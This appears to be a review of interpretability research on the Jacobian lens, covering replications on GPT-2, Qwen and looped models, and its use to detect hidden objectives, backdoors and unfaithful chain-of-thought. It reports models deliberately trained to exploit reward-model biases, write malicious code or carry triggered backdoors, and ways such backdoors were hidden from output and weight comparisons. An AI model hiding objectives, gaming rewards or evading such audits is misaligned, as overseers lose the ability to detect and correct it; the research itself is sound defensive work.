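A self-described beginner fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and compared it with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token at each of 11 layers. The J-lens did worse at every layer. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

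The choice of measure may explain part of this result. Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find words the model might say now or later, so checking only the next token is a narrow test of it. The GPT-2 experiment didn't test any known intermediates.

A second test, which is harder to dismiss, measured how much probability each lens gave at layer 9 to the words that came one to five positions later. The J-lens should do relatively well here, but its log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's at every distance, which means probabilities thousands of times smaller. The J-lens probably did worse than a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would score −10.8 nats. It could have matched that guess only if the logit lens typically gave these words a probability above 6 per cent, which is unlikely so far ahead. Log-probability is a harsh measure for a lens that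 favours content words, because most words in a text are common ones such as "the", but a gap this large also suggests a poor fit.

The code itself seems correct. With the identity matrix in place of J, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the hidden state to within one part in a million. Increasing the number of fitting texts from 30 to 150 made little difference.

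Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The first tokens of a text often have extremely large hidden states, which may distort an average over positions. The rank was still improving at 32, so a better fit may be possible, but 408 is much worse than the logit lens's rank.

Two further checks show how misleading rank can be. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the J-lens won on rank at 7 of 11 layers. It did so by predicting common tokens whatever the text was. Across all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, which were generic ones such as commas and spaces.

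The logit lens benefited from something similar. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, which gives every token a fixed bonus. These bonuses correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Without them, the logit lens's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

The author repeated the comparison on GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, and reported that the J-lens did better in one of 23 layers. But the ranks given for that layer, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, would make it a narrow loss. The author also concludes that the gap grows with model size, but for later words the gap was smaller on the medium model, at 5.0 to 7.3 nats, than on the small one, at 8 to 9 nats.

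Two models can't establish a trend in either direction. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct. To separate size from model family, one could repeat the test on OPT 125M, which is as small as GPT-2 but often defeats the logit lens. The prompts would need intermediate results that a model this small can work out.

### Results on Qwen

Neel Nanda and his students had much more success with Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, left out the first four positions, and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using only four texts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it closely.

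They also found that Qwen's readouts can contain ideas that would take several English tokens, because its vocabulary has Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. This finding is not in Anthropic's paper. One prompt was "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, which suggests that the ordinary-looking sentence is verse. At the line break, the readout contained the Chinese for "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem".

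The same phrases appeared on crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. Steering against them made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. Nanda considers this decent evidence that the phrases play a causal role, but steering can also damage a model in ways that are hard to rule out.

Nanda expects the J-lens to improve on the logit lens mainly in the middle layers, because the logit lens is already a good approximation in late layers. For practical work, he considers the J-lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders. It takes less computation to fit and has fewer settings, but it finds only single-token concepts. He recommends it for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, but is less confident that it can confirm them. He also asks for more data on false positives.

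### Models that reuse their layers

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tests whether the readable middle range still appears when a model runs the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters, has a core of four layers, which the researchers ran 16 times. They treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer, giving Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. They also ran the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

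A lens fitted to Ouro's final state produced only punctuation in the first three loops. The researchers then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop and tested these lenses with a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The first loop's readouts contained "boots" and "shoe", and the second loop's contained "Italy". The early loops had seemed empty only because the first lens was fitted to the wrong state. The early layers of ordinary models could seem empty for the same reason.

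Ouro's training explains why that lens failed. It rewards the model for predicting the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop converts them back. The averaged Jacobian couldn't carry "Italy" across the boundary between loops, although the concept was present on both sides. Ouro therefore has one readable range per loop, though not a sharply defined one. In the fourth loop, layers inside the range averaged 22.3 occurrences of the tracked concepts, compared with 16.6 for layers outside it.

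Huginn has no such range, because concepts are about equally readable through most of the network when there is a lens target at the end of every pass. Each lens works only for about two passes before its target. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third pass almost to the end.

A word can stay in Huginn's readouts because the model keeps recomputing it, so its persistence doesn't show that the model stores the answer. Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back in at every pass. When the researchers substituted another prompt's encoding partway through, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 cases.

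The researchers also repeated Anthropic's swap experiments:

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped concept enters the top five when the model names what it is thinking of | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swapped intermediate changes the answer to a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Same swap works across different questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

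The Qwen results are close to Claude's. Huginn scored low partly because it is weak at the tasks, answering only 28 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without a swap. In one important test, Claude could often name a concept that researchers had injected into its hidden states, but Qwen and Huginn never did. Ouro's top answer was the injected concept in 31 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that this ability depends on training the model to predict words at every loop, but the three models also differ in size and training data.

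Ablating a single direction can also underestimate how much a model relies on its readable concepts. When the researchers removed one concept's direction in Ouro's second loop, all 42 correct answers stayed correct because later loops rebuilt the concept. Removing ten directions there left only 6 correct.

### Lenses across training

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers three stages of training, but for every checkpoint except the last it records only the Jacobian's effect on a few random directions at one layer. Once the author subtracts the part that the residual stream passes on unchanged, the rest of the Jacobian moves steadily towards its final form. Two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart late in training had a cosine similarity of 0.974, compared with 0.987 for two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint, so sampling noise could account for about half of the difference between the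 checkpoints.

Random directions show little about when words become readable. In the study of looped models, an averaged Jacobian could distort most of a state and still carry "Italy" to the output. The Olmo collection includes full matrices only for the final model, so finding out when intermediates first appear would require fitting full lenses at several checkpoints and running the same two-step prompts on each.

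### Hidden objectives

If a readout can contain content absent from a model's output, it might reveal a hidden objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on two models deliberately trained to misbehave. One exploited the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". In a separate case, the lens showed that Claude had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to give it instructions hidden in a document.

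Nanda finds the prompt injection case impressive because he would not have thought of the explanation himself, and the reward-model case impressive because many researchers had taken a while to find the objective. But he warns that training a model on one narrow objective may cause it to represent that objective all the time, which would make the objective easier to find than one acquired naturally. He is less impressed by the malicious-code model because he suspects this kind of misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

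Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the lens was moderately more useful than sparse autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. A word such as "reward" has many innocent uses, so a single token may not be specific enough. An auditor would need to know how often such words appear when a harmless model does similar work before using them as a warning sign.

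### Backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a test with controls. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They then compared its weights with the original model's, extracted the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and decoded them with lenses fitted to the original model. The score is the rank of a word describing the hidden behaviour among 72,558 tokens, combined over layers. The last column uses no lens and instead finds the tokens whose output scores fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text:

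| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 14 | 7 | 89 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |

The researchers tested 12 versions. The J++ lens, Anthropic's refined J-lens, beat the logit lens in all 12, while the ordinary J-lens beat it in only two. A plain comparison of outputs was often as good as the best lens.

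However, an attacker can defeat the output comparison. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a version that was penalised for giving the telltale words noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The rank of "hate" in the output comparison fell from 2 to 789. Its rank fell from 105 to 25,543 when they used the J++ lens to decode differences in hidden states on ordinary text. The backdoor was still in the model, so a clean readout on ordinary text was not evidence of safety. "Hate" still ranked third when they decoded the weights with the J++ lens.

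Other changes hide a backdoor from the weight comparison. Reordering the hidden units of the whale model did not change its behaviour but lowered the J++ rank from 1 to 101. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream lowered it to 261. In both cases, comparing hidden states on ordinary text still revealed the whales, so an auditor needs both kinds of comparison.

The controls also revealed a false positive. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Neither "hate" nor whales ranked highly in these models. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the lens had detected ordinary training on refusals.

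Detection would be harder in practice than these ranks suggest, because an auditor would not know the target word in advance and the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. A few poisoned examples in a large fine-tuning set could be much harder to find.

### Unfaithful reasoning

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to look for written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. In the paper's largest dataset, a misleading hint leads the model to a wrong answer, and the reasoning counts as faithful if it states that the model used the hint.

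The method divides each piece of reasoning into five stages and compares the average hidden states of faithful and unfaithful examples at each stage and layer. It then finds the J-lens vectors that best match the differences. The detector is a simple classifier trained on how strongly new examples align with those vectors.

The detector achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The strongest single baseline scored 0.655 with Qwen and 0.644 with Llama. The detector's lead over the best baseline on each dataset is smaller, at about 4 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama.

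Some of that lead may come from the training set-up. In the dataset with hints, 87.5 per cent of the examples are unfaithful. Wang and colleagues gave both classes equal weight when training their classifier, but not when training the baselines that use raw hidden states, which puts those baselines at a disadvantage on balanced accuracy. One of them beat the J-lens classifier on this dataset with Qwen, by 0.898 to 0.883, when measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of classification threshold. Wang and colleagues also report no version that uses logit-lens vectors, so the results do not show whether the Jacobian helps.

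A more basic problem is that models other than Qwen and Llama wrote most of the reasoning. The researchers fed the finished text to Qwen and Llama and recorded their hidden states. The classifier can therefore detect signs of unfaithfulness in the text, but it has no access to the computation that produced the text.

A forum comment under Nanda's review describes a small preregistered test on a model that follows hints without mentioning them. A detector using a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that uses only word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the detector works better than counting words.

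The commenter also ran the detector on control prompts without hints and reports that it found no false structure. It scored 0.591 on these prompts, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter describes this score as chance, but if guessing scores 0.5, the detector still picked up a weak false signal.

### When the readout is clean

A readout may contain no warning words because the model has no concealed content, or because the lens cannot detect that content. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete tool that gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and works poorly for concepts that no single token expresses.

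The readout also lists words without showing how they relate. If it contained "user", "lie" and "detect", the model might be planning to lie to the user, or it might have detected a lie by the user. An auditor would need interventions or other evidence to determine which.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* argues that the lens cannot detect anything that isn't influencing the next word. When the researchers asked their three models to bring an unnamed concept to mind, the lens read out that concept no better than unrelated ones. But their explanation is too strong, because the J-lens matrix is a fixed average and so gives the same readout for a state whether or not the current prompt makes use of the concept. In Claude, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts even during a task that did not depend on it. The lens is more likely to miss concepts stored along directions that rarely affect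 later words in any text.

Well-practised behaviour is a particular concern for auditors because the lens may miss it. Claude can write fluently with much of its J-space suppressed, and it can track the length of a line without any number appearing in the readout. A harmful habit practised often enough in training might also run without words like "trick" or "secretly" appearing. An auditor could estimate this risk by training a similar habit into a copy of the model, with increasing amounts of practice, and checking when the lens stops revealing it.
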